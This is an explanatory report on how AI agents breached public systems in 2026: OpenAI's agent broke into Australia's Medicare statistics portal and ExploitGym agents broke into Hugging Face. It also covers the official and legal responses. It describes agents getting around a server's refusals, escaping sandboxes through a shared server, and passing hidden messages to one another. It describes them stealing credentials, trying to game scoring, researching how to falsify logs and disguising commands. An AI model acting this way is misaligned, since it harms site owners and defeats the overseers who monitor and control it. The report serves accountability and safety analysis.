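# How governments respond when AI agents breach public systems

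## AI agents, unreleased models and the bodies that respond

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, accessed parts of an Australian government website without permission. The site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, publishes aggregate figures on the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach in August, told the government in September, and apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

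Cyprus Mail reported that this could be the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. Governments have long had agencies, laws and routines for dealing with hackers, but these were awkward to apply here because, according to OpenAI, no person chose to break in, and because customers could not use the model involved.

### How an agent works and how developers test one

An AI model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line (a window where typed instructions run programs). The agent takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The model receives a task and produces an instruction, such as to open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next instruction, and this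 repeats until the model gives an answer or the software stops it.

A person writes an AI agent's task and may read the log afterwards, but usually nobody watches the agent work, and developers run too many agents for people to watch them all. OpenAI's review of its records in the summer of 2026 covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

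In training, the developer sets tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In an evaluation, the developer, or an outside body working with it, sets tasks to find out what the model can do and how it behaves. Training and evaluation runs can look identical, and OpenAI places the Medicare breach in "internal training and evaluation" without separating the two. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it gives its models a broad collection of detailed research questions, like those users might ask, and expects them to answer from published statistics. The question in this case was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

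This was an unreleased model, meaning one that its developer trains, tests or uses internally but has not made available to customers. IT-Online also quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was experimental, internal-only and not intended for public release. A legal duty that begins when a company launches a product would therefore never have applied to it.

In the Medicare case, the task more or less required giving the model access to the open internet, because a model can hardly practise finding published statistics without going where governments publish them. The reason is different in tests of hacking ability. A post by OpenAI (2026) on outside testing describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). The institute built simulated networks and told agents to break in and retrieve a "flag",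 a hidden item that proves the break-in worked. It left internet access on so that the agents could download their own tools and act more like real attackers. It also switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch hacking, because a filter that blocks an attack prevents testers from seeing whether the model could have carried it out.

Models can also get internet access by mistake. Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, meant to run its exercises in isolation and told the models they had no connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one. Even where everyone intended a live connection, the terms could be unclear. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had somewhat different expectations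 of how the tests would run.

Measuring a model's ability to hack is a good reason to lower its safeguards, as in the British test. That reason doesn't apply to the Medicare portal case, where nobody was trying to measure hacking and the agent was working on a question about skin medicines. OpenAI says the model ran without the full set of safeguards that its public products have, but doesn't give a comparable reason for this.

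These set-ups have a further weakness. Some of a test's limits are physical or technical, such as a machine being unable to reach a particular network, while others exist only in the written instructions. When a tester deliberately removes a technical limit, the instructions are most of what keeps the agents within the test. The UK institute named several systems as out of scope but did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. Some of the agents went beyond the test, and the institute has identified that omission as a possible contributing cause.

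### A refusal, and another route

Suppose an agent has to find out how much a government spends per person on one type of medicine. It requests a table from a statistics site, and the server refuses the request. A junior researcher would try another page, perhaps write to the department, and eventually report that the figure isn't public.

The agent can also report that a site refused its request. But the model receives the refusal as more text, and may respond by trying a different page or a different form of the query. This is ordinary research, and a developer presumably wants a good deal of it, since many refusals on the web are only broken links and badly filled-in forms. Then the model writes a request that makes the server run commands it should never accept from a stranger. The agent has gone from searching a public website to breaking into it, although no one asked it to and its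 goal never changed.

That final step is misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by an AI system that its developer or user did not intend or authorise. The industry calls this "misalignment". In a statement that Citizen Digital covered in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI conceded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or deployment.

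Misaligned behaviour need not be a crime or even a security problem. An agent that cheats on a test inside a sealed computer is misaligned but has harmed no outsider. Misalignment also differs from misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system against a victim. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), first published on 6 July, just before the breach came to light, warns of misuse by malicious actors, who may use AI to find weaknesses and exploit them within hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the Medicare breach, by contrast, was not "malicious", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reported.

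Albanese also said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and his deputy, Richard Marles, spoke of it choosing to "scale the fence", in remarks reported by Information Age. The remarks fairly describe the order of events, in which the agent was blocked and then got around the blocks, but they also imply a state of mind that no one has shown the agent had. This matters legally because serious crimes usually require proof of a fault element, a state of mind such as intention or recklessness, and a court would look for it in a person or a company.

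### Four kinds of official response

When Albanese disclosed the breach in late September, he announced a taskforce to carry out an urgent review, a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), and advice on whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police (AFP). In early November the AFP said it had received no formal report of crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. News reports tended to treat the measures as one. Cyprus Mail, for example, wrote that "Australia has launched an investigation", which readers could take to mean a criminal one.

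The technical incident response started first. The people who run the affected system lead this work, in this case Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Its security staff confirmed that the weakness was real, took the portal offline and checked the logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported. In a text message that Information Age reproduces, the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, summed up the early effort to the minister's office as "verification, mitigation and hunt". "Hunt" here means a search for further traces of an intruder.

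An agency has all the power it needs over its own systems but much less over the developer. The documents behind the timeline show ASD making requests of OpenAI. It asked the company's Australian team for more context, then helped schedule a call with security staff in San Francisco for five days later. A technical response can repair or retire a system and produce an account of what happened to it, but it does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

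The taskforce was a different kind of body, an executive review, in which the government examines its own conduct and rules. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led it. According to The Straits Times, its questions were whether the breach broke any laws and where there were gaps in the laws and processes covering AI-related cyber incidents and the government's own use of AI. Ministers can tell their departments to cooperate with such a review. But an internal review can't summon witnesses, as a royal commission can under its own statute, so it depends on what a company agrees to hand over.

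An executive review produces advice. The rapid review led to 18 recommendations, which the government accepted and published on 10 November. The government withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders can therefore read the recommendations but not all of the findings behind them.

A parliamentary inquiry answers to Parliament, not to ministers, and works largely in public. On 20 August, five weeks before Albanese announced the breach, the government backed an opposition proposal for a joint select committee on artificial intelligence, according to MLex's *New parliamentary committee on AI to be established in Australia* (2026). "Joint" means that members come from both houses, and "select" means that Parliament sets the committee up for one subject. Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's briefing, lists that subject as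 the economic, legal, security and social dimensions of AI, and the breach then gave the committee a specific case to consider.

Committees of the Australian Parliament can normally order people to attend and hand over documents, and a house may punish a refusal as contempt. Such an order is hard to enforce against an executive in San Francisco, but the issue did not arise in October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared, apologised and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI and Anthropic both told Parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could still choose whether to do so, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI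 breach*.

An inquiry cannot convict anyone or change the law by itself, but it can get statements on the record and make recommendations. A question from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, at a hearing led the AFP to state that it had no investigation under way. Parliamentary privilege restricts how a court may use what witnesses say to a committee, however, so a prosecutor cannot treat an apology there as a confession.

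A criminal investigation is the only one of these processes that can lead to a conviction. The AFP runs it for federal crimes. With a warrant, officers can search premises and seize records, although a suspect can generally decline to answer questions. They then prepare a brief of evidence for the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, an independent office that decides whether to lay charges. None of this happened after the Medicare breach. The AFP saw "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage", as quoted in Information Age. Separately, the rapid review proposed that the Attorney-General's Department, the AFP and the Department of Home Affairs consider rewriting the criminal law, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites The Guardian.

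Australia had no standing AI regulator with the power to demand records and impose penalties after the breach, as regulators can after a banking failure or an air accident. "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models," Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times in September. An early briefing to the minister responsible for Services Australia had said the breach had no regulatory implications. In November the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator through legislation planned for 2027.

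### The Australian bodies

Two of the Australian bodies, the AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI, were new in 2026. The institute tests and analyses models, while the office oversees the design of national AI standards, which are rules for companies. Neither could fine OpenAI. The Straits Times puts the institute's funding at A$30 million over four years, against roughly A$120 million a year for its British equivalent, which is about sixteen times as much per year.

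| Body | What it does | Where it comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Administers Medicare and other government programs | Ran the breached portal and led the technical response |
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Intelligence agency that also runs the national cyber security centre | Helped Services Australia and contacted OpenAI |
| National Cyber Security Coordinator | Senior official who coordinates the government's handling of major cyber incidents | Coordination across agencies |
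| AI Safety Institute | Monitors, tests and analyses new AI models, within the industry department | Due to carry out independent safety assessments under the planned law |
| Office of AI | Oversees the design of national AI standards; created in July 2026 | Policy for future rules |
| Australian Federal Police (AFP) | Investigates federal crimes | Would run any criminal investigation |
| Attorney-General's Department | Advises the government on federal criminal law | Considers changes to criminal offences |
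| Joint Select Committee | Members of both houses of Parliament, inquiring into AI | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 |

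## Security standards and AI laws in mid-2026

OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, according to Information Age. Almost all the Australian security rules in force that morning applied to Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal. It had to meet government-wide standards, assess itself against them every year and report significant incidents. OpenAI had no matching duties, because Australia had no law written for AI developers and the government had confirmed three months earlier that it would rely on existing laws. California and the European Union had AI laws in force by then, but those laws mostly required incident reports only for much worse harm than this.

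### The standards for Australian agencies

The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) sets out how Australian Government bodies must protect their people, information and resources. It is government policy, not a statute. The Department of Home Affairs reviews the framework every year and issued the latest edition on 1 July 2026, according to its *PSPF Annual Release* (2026). The breach came twelve days earlier, so the 2025 edition applied. The difference between the editions probably matters little here. In *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026), the department highlighted changes including AI training for staff and rules for people who use their own devices at work.

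The framework binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. There were 102 of them in mid-2025, and Services Australia is one. The framework is only recommended practice for another 92 government corporations and companies. Each bound agency rates its own compliance once a year and sends the result to its minister and Home Affairs.

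The technical core of the framework is the Essential Eight, a set of security measures drawn up by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The percentages below are the shares of government bodies that had reached the required standard in each measure in 2024–25. They come from ASD's annual report to Parliament, *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025).

| Measure | What an agency does | Bodies at Level 2 or above |
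|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | Installs suppliers' security fixes for its software | 56% |
| Patch operating systems | Does the same for the systems that run its computers | 62% |
| Multi-factor authentication | Asks for at least two proofs of identity at login | 34% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | Limits who can change important settings | 46% |
| Application control | Allows only approved programs to run | 48% |
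| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Checks the small programs embedded in documents | 81% |
| User application hardening | Switches off risky features in everyday software | 49% |
| Regular backups | Keeps copies of systems and data for recovery | 67% |

ASD grades each measure from Level 0 to Level 3, and an agency's overall level is that of its weakest measure. Higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers. Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents* describes Level 2 attackers as "willing to invest more time in a target" and in better tools. Agencies bound by the requirement have had to reach Level 2 since 1 July 2022. An agency that cannot apply a measure in full may use a substitute that gives equivalent protection.

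Most agencies do not comply. In 2025, 22 per cent of government bodies reached Level 2 overall, up from 15 per cent in 2024 but below the 25 per cent of 2023. ASD had made Level 2 harder to reach in November 2023, which explains most of the fall. The 22 per cent is a share of all 180 bodies that answered ASD's survey, and only 101 of them were required to reach Level 2, so the figure does not directly show how many agencies broke the rule. But even if the roughly 40 bodies at Level 2 were all among those 101, about 60 agencies fell short of the requirement. ASD doesn't publish results for named agencies, because attackers could use them, so outsiders can't learn from the survey which level Services Australia reached.

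Agencies' own PSPF returns look much better. *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) in February 2026, states that 92 per cent of entities reported effective compliance overall and 79 per cent for technology security. ASD had warned that the two exercises use different assessment models and might not match. Self-assessment probably also explains part of the gap. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reported that the government would pilot checks on agencies' returns to counter the "optimism bias" of organisations that assess themselves.

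It is hard to tell whether full compliance would have kept the agent out. The agent sent its instructions through the portal's public interface and needed no account or password, so a second login check would have made no difference. Backups and rules about macros would not have helped either. Patching would have helped if a fix for the weakness was already available. Application control and tighter privileges might have limited what the agent could do once the server began running its instructions.

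Patching is also where old systems cause the most trouble. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the portal was a legacy system. "Legacy" usually means that the supplier has stopped or limited security updates, so an agency may have nothing to install. In ASD's survey, 59 per cent of government bodies said legacy technology had held back their work on the Essential Eight. Their most common reasons for keeping it were a lack of money and the lack of a workable replacement.

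Home Affairs can also issue mandatory directions. One from July 2024 required agencies to identify and actively manage the risks of vulnerable technologies, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under PSPF*. On a plain reading, this covered an ageing public portal, but an agency can manage a risk for years without removing it. A 2026 direction on "AI-Enabled Risks", listed by the department, is firmer because it requires agencies to reduce the risks that arise from vulnerable legacy systems.

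The PSPF also requires agencies to report "significant or externally reportable" incidents to ASD. In 2024–25 only 35 per cent of government bodies reported at least half of the incidents they saw, although ASD thought many of the unreported incidents might have been too minor to qualify. An agency can report only the incidents it notices, and the duty does not require outside companies to disclose them.

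### The frontier AI advisory

The government had anticipated part of the danger. Home Affairs had released a PSPF advisory on frontier AI by 1 June 2026, when GovTech Review's *Getting the basics right* (2026) covered it. In an accompanying notice, *Policy Advisory* (2026), the department warned of a "vulnerability storm". It argued that frontier AI increases the danger and speeds up the consequences of existing problems, particularly known weaknesses, legacy systems and poor upkeep.

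The advice itself was conventional. According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, Home Affairs told agencies to:

- put compliance with the PSPF, the Essential Eight and ASD's Information Security Manual first;
- confirm which executives were accountable for cyber risk;
- follow the guidance from ASD and Home Affairs;
- find and fix the gaps that attackers with AI could exploit.

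The department thought agencies did not need the most advanced models to defend themselves. ASD said in companion guidance that AI could help defenders detect and respond to attacks, but only once they had dealt with the security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

iTnews also called the advisory mandatory. The department's own account is different: in the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF*, advisories are "guidance products" that help agencies to apply the framework. That is the better guide to their status, and the confusion is understandable, since this advisory mostly told agencies to do things that the PSPF already required. It added urgency but no new duty. It also left little time. An agency that read it on 1 June had eighteen days before the breach, which is hardly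 enough to replace an old system.

The advisory was written with hostile attackers in mind. New Zealand's cyber security agency adapted it for its own government three days later, and NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026) refers to "malicious actors" who use frontier models to work "faster, cheaper and at greater scale". The Medicare breach did not involve that kind of misuse. The difference hardly matters for securing a website, because anyone who finds a weakness can use it, but it matters more after a breach. An agency that expects malicious intruders prepares for them to hide, and may have no good process for dealing with a company that reports itself.

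The breach fell in the first week of ASD's consultation on revising the Essential Eight. The consultation ran from 15 June to 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre closes consultation on the evolution of the Essential Eight* (2026). Gliddon's *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* (2026) reported that ASD planned to add a series of "Essentials", starting with ordinary office IT and later covering areas such as industrial systems. In June, ASD also added new AI controls to its Information Security Manual. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* pointed out that these controls sit outside the Essential Eight's maturity levels, so an agency could reach Level 2 without applying any of them.

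The most relevant advice for an old statistics portal came too late, in the Australian Signals Directorate's July guidance on AI-enabled attacks. The agency recommended that organisations list all their internet-facing services every day, remove the unnecessary ones, and replace those that suppliers no longer support. It also advised boards to accept that public services would sometimes go offline briefly for urgent repairs.

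### The 2024 audit of Services Australia

Two years before the breach, the Australian National Audit Office, which independently audits government bodies for Parliament, examined how Services Australia and the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC handle cyber incidents. It asked whether each agency had suitable procedures and could investigate, respond to and recover from an incident. The auditors compared the agencies' documents with the PSPF and ASD's guidelines, met security staff, walked through the response processes and tested a sample. After talking to ASD, they left some technical detail out of the published report in case attackers used it. The audit covered how the agencies handle incidents already under way, so it is weak evidence on whether any particular website was easy to break into.

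The auditors found both agencies "partly effective" and judged neither well placed to keep its services running, or to restore them, after a significant incident. Services Australia had an incident response plan and software that collects security logs and ranks the alerts. But it had no policy on managing cyber incidents and no deadlines for assessing and escalating alerts. It had not defined how to investigate an incident or set up a process for retrieving and analysing archived logs. It made regular backups, though not for every platform, and had never tested restoring from them as part of its disaster planning.

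The agency's view of itself was not especially flattering either. For 2022–23 it had put its overall PSPF maturity at Level 2 of 4, or "substantial". (This was a separate scale from the Essential Eight's, despite the similar name.)

The audit office made ten recommendations to Services Australia, which agreed to all of them. They asked the agency to:

- update its program for detecting threats from its own staff;
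- complete its registers of critical systems and data;
- adopt a policy on cyber incidents;
- report to management on continuous monitoring and improvement;
- set deadlines and responsibilities for reporting incidents;
- define how it investigates incidents and preserves evidence;
- create a process for searching archived logs, with time limits for handling alerts;
- plan for backups and for the recovery of critical systems;
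- check that recovery from all its backups works;
- use what it learns from each incident to revise its procedures.

Some of these bear directly on what happened in 2026. An agency with incomplete registers can more easily lose track of an old portal. OpenAI's notice arrived in September, nearly three months after the break-in, so anyone checking the company's account had to go back to the logs from June.

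It is unclear how many of the ten Services Australia had completed by then. The audit office published another report on the agency in December 2025, but it was a separate privacy audit, not a follow-up. The verdict was again "partly effective", according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Privacy incidents had risen from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, and the agency had processed only 27 per cent of confirmed breaches within the required time. The audit also gives reason for caution about recommendations that an agency has merely agreed to. Internal auditors had asked for a central register of suspected data breaches in September 2023, and Services Australia recorded their recommendations as closed the following month. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that the audit office had not verified that the agency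 had carried them out.

The privacy audit also exposed a gap in the law. The agency acknowledged in its plans that it could not legally compel other organisations to tell it about breaches affecting the credentials it issues. The auditors recommended that the government consider arrangements for timely notice when a breach at another organisation involved identifiers such as Medicare numbers. Such arrangements would have covered a hospital or insurer that lost patients' details, but would not clearly have covered OpenAI, which found no evidence that its agent had reached any personal information.

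### Australia's choice to rely on existing law

Australia considered an AI statute but did not have one by 2026. In September 2024 the government consulted on mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, and one of the options was a dedicated AI Act. Two months later the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence backed that option, recommending a new law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. It wanted the list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, so the law would have covered OpenAI's products. It might still have missed an experimental model that no customer could use, because it would have regulated AI by its uses.

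The Australian Government took a different course in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and kept to it in its March reply to the Senate committee. It wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks" (Australian Government, 2026). It answered the committee's recommendations in thematic groups and in effect rejected the call for a dedicated Act.

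There was a reasonable case for this. Australia already had laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, discrimination and workplace safety that apply whether or not a company uses AI. Ministers could amend these laws as particular problems appeared. In August 2024, for example, they amended the law to make clear that the offences for sharing sexual images without consent cover images made or altered with AI. The government also wanted to keep its rules in line with other countries' and avoid needless burdens on business.

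The approach is weak, at least for a case like the Medicare breach, because the laws on the government's list mostly concern an organisation's dealings with its customers, its workers or other people's data. They don't cover how a developer runs experiments on an unreleased model. None of them clearly requires a developer whose agent breaks into a website to tell the site's owner, at least when no personal information is involved. The Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but the offence applies after the event and doesn't specify what safeguards a developer should use.

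The government set up the AI Safety Institute instead of a regulator, partly to help ministers and existing regulators keep the law up to date with AI. The institute had no powers of its own, so it would depend on developers to show it unreleased models.

The government addressed AI incidents in two sentences of its March reply. It wrote that it was taking "proactive steps" to prepare for one and that the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework would be the governing policy. That framework is for managing potential crises, so the Medicare breach, which Marles called "relatively minor", may have been too small for it to apply.

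### AI laws abroad

Two foreign laws covered large AI developers in June 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they meet the Act by signing and following the EU's voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53 had applied since 1 January 2026.

Other American states were also adopting AI laws. New York had passed its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Neither law could have bound OpenAI at the time of the breach.

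The EU, California and New York all identify the most powerful models partly by the number of calculations used to train them, which is a rough measure of scale. The table lists the main terms.

| Law | Who is covered | Reportable incidents | Deadline | Models used only inside the company | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Generally not: the Act excludes models in research, development or prototyping before release | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
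| EU code of practice | Providers of such models that sign it | As in the Act, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Depends on the Act's scope | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above US$500 million in annual revenue | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes; the largest developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use | US$1 million per violation, for the largest developers |
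| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on thresholds close to California's | Close to California's | 72 hours | Close to California's | US$1 million, or US$3 million for repeat violations |

California's SB 53 comes closest to describing the Medicare breach. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but the risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law's loss-of-control category requires a death or an injury. Its deception category covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not one that gets around a website's refusals. OpenAI could therefore have complied fully with SB 53 without reporting the breach.

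The European position is less clear. The code gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which can include cyberattacks involving their models. An intrusion into a government server might qualify, but the intruder took mostly aggregate statistics and file names, so the breach may not count as serious. Because OpenAI never meant to release the model, it could also argue that the Act's exclusion for research and development applies, which would make the seriousness of the breach irrelevant.

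California and the EU take nearly opposite approaches to unreleased models. The EU regulates products, and most of a developer's duties apply only if it places a model on the European market. California's definitions depend on how much computing power a developer used in training, so a model can count as a frontier model before it has any customers. This is an advantage in a case like the Medicare one, although the high threshold for harm cancels most of it.

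Even if the incident had been reportable, the developer would have had no legal duty to tell Australia. SB 53 requires a developer to report to California's Office of Emergency Services or, when lives are in immediate danger, to an appropriate authority such as the police. The EU Act requires a report to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in Europe. Neither law requires the developer to notify the owner of the computer its agent broke into, or the owner's government.

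## The Hugging Face breach and official responses abroad, July to November 2026

Three weeks after the Australian Medicare breach, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This breach was much larger, and Hugging Face noticed it within days. OpenAI then searched the records of its past runs for similar behaviour and found the Medicare breach in August.

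American and European officials had been asking OpenAI questions for weeks by the time Australia learned of its own case. Their powers to get answers varied widely.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access, and had to retrieve a flag from a target program. The filters that normally block hacking were off, as in the British institute's test.

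Two models took part in the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to customers in a version with more safeguards. The other model, which was unreleased, did most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes it as highly persistent, trained partly to work with other agents, and used by only a few OpenAI staff.

OpenAI let agents in the sandboxes fetch software they needed from a shared internal server. From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. They found passwords and other credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, and combined these with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on its production servers, took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

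The same server let the agents communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages on the server. They had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

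OpenAI had several chances to stop the breach earlier, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table follows OpenAI's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to reach the internet through the software server and failed | No response described |
| 12–13 May | Several began leaving notes for one another on the server | No response described |
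| 26 May | Some reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Some scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use crashed the server | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and fixed some weaknesses |
| 7 July | – | The hacking tests resumed |
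| 19–20 July | Some broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

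### The apparent motive

Fifteen American state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter on 3 August that the agents had set out to steal an answer key (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The independent investigation gives a different explanation.

Some of the ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible, because the weakness in the target program could not be used in the way the task required. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags that served as answers without breaking into the targets. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring system would also check their logs and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

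As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never built that check into the scoring. The agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox.

The evidence for this motive is mostly "chain of thought", the text that a model writes while it works through a task. This is much better than guessing from the attack alone, and it also shows agents recognising that Hugging Face was outside their assigned task. But the record is imperfect, because agents had researched ways to falsify their own logs, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command it ran. All the disguises the investigators saw were small in scale.

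### What the investigators could see

Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. This was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, but it used roughly US$400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

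OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators were to look only at 7 to 13 July. The official period in fact began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's response. The independent report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains almost nothing about what OpenAI's staff knew or when. For that, outsiders have to rely on the company's account, including the chronology above.

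OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the independent report, except a description of its scope and terms. The investigators wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They acknowledged that they knew a severe report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by the findings.

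The investigation did not cover some of the agents' activity. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI that other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks.

### Breaches at other companies

Developers other than OpenAI had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Meta also said that its models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, named Google DeepMind as another developer that had lost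 control of agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the Hugging Face breach was still the most serious case his company had seen.

### Requests from Congress and the states

The first American responses were letters. On 31 July members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The fifteen attorneys general followed three days later. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop running tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control. (OpenAI had already disabled ExploitGym on 20 July.)

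A letter like this can't force a company to stop anything, but the state attorneys general who sent it enforce the consumer-protection and privacy laws they said OpenAI might have broken. The letter also put OpenAI on notice that a court could punish it for destroying evidence if the attorneys general later sued.

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over a wide range of documents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He particularly wanted to know why OpenAI had let the tests continue after signs of trouble, which he called "reckless". The independent investigators had not examined that question. Hawley acknowledged the investigators' limited scope and complained that they could not query the unreleased model, which he said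 was involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

Hawley's authority comes from Congress's power to gather information for making laws. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, and a witness who defies one risks prosecution for contempt, but he began with a written request. OpenAI said publicly that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

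Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, had already found out how little a request may produce. He wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and received a reply on 31 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) listed what the reply had left out:

- how often models had reached the internet without authorisation from training or test environments;
- whether, as news reports had claimed, some earlier tests ran with monitoring systems disconnected;
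- how often in the past year an internal model had exceeded its limits, and whom OpenAI had told;
- whether OpenAI had shared anything about the incident with law enforcement or another government agency;
- what had happened to the data and credentials that the agents took.

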